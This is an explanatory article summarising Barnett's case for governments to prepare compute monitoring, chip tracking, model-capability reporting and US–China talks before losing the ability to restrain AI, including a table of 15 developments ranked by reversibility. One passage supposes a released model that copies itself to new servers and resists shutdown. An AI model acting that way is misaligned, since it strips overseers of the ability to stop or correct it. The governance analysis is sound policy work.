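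Barnett argues that if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained. They could look for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons, or let chips run only approved models. While the weights were still in one data centre, guards and good computer security might keep them there. After a public release, officials would have to find and monitor every small cluster able to run the model.

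Cloud companies could do part of this monitoring, since AI companies already watch for customers trying to make weapons. But a person or program would have to examine what millions of people ask their models to do. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and say it would be morally undesirable to try. Ansari cites a warning that limits low enough to block small dangerous models would also disrupt much harmless academic and business work.

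Stopping a released model would be even more disruptive if it could copy itself to new servers and resist shutdown. Barnett describes a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these measures might fail, because some data centres have shielding. Testing models before release and protecting their weights would be far less disruptive, although tests can miss abilities that later training brings out.

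### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection; nobody can credibly punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Officials lose track of existing chips; officials lose track of new chip production; dispersed training improves; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
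| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods become more efficient; new kinds of AI need far less compute; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases a model that can operate without people |

The judgements depend on what counts as a reversal. Barnett thinks improvements in dispersed training are difficult but not impossible to reverse, yet nobody can withdraw a published training method, whatever its purpose. Governments could respond to a new method by monitoring smaller clusters too, although they would then be watching more people. They have no similar response to a released model that runs on a home computer.

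Barnett admits that nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to release. Governments might recognise the point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett advises them to prepare early in five ways:

- Find existing chips, crack down on smuggling and require location checks in new chips. Encourage small customers to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them.
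- Keep chipmaking in a few countries by controlling exports of the machines it needs.
- Pay for research on monitoring devices that can withstand attacks by states.
- Require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips. Protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors at the companies permanently.
- Begin talks between the United States and China, starting with an exchange of information about large data centres and progress in AI.

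Barnett says these steps would cost relatively little today, and none of them would stop anyone from training a model. The burden would be uneven, though, because small companies and universities that had to rent chips would depend more on the few companies that own large data centres. Tighter export controls could also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theory model in which overly strict controls speed up a rival's innovation and overly loose ones let smuggling continue.

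Reporting and talks carry less risk of this kind. Governments could start both without new technology, and the information would be useful even if they later decided against a treaty.
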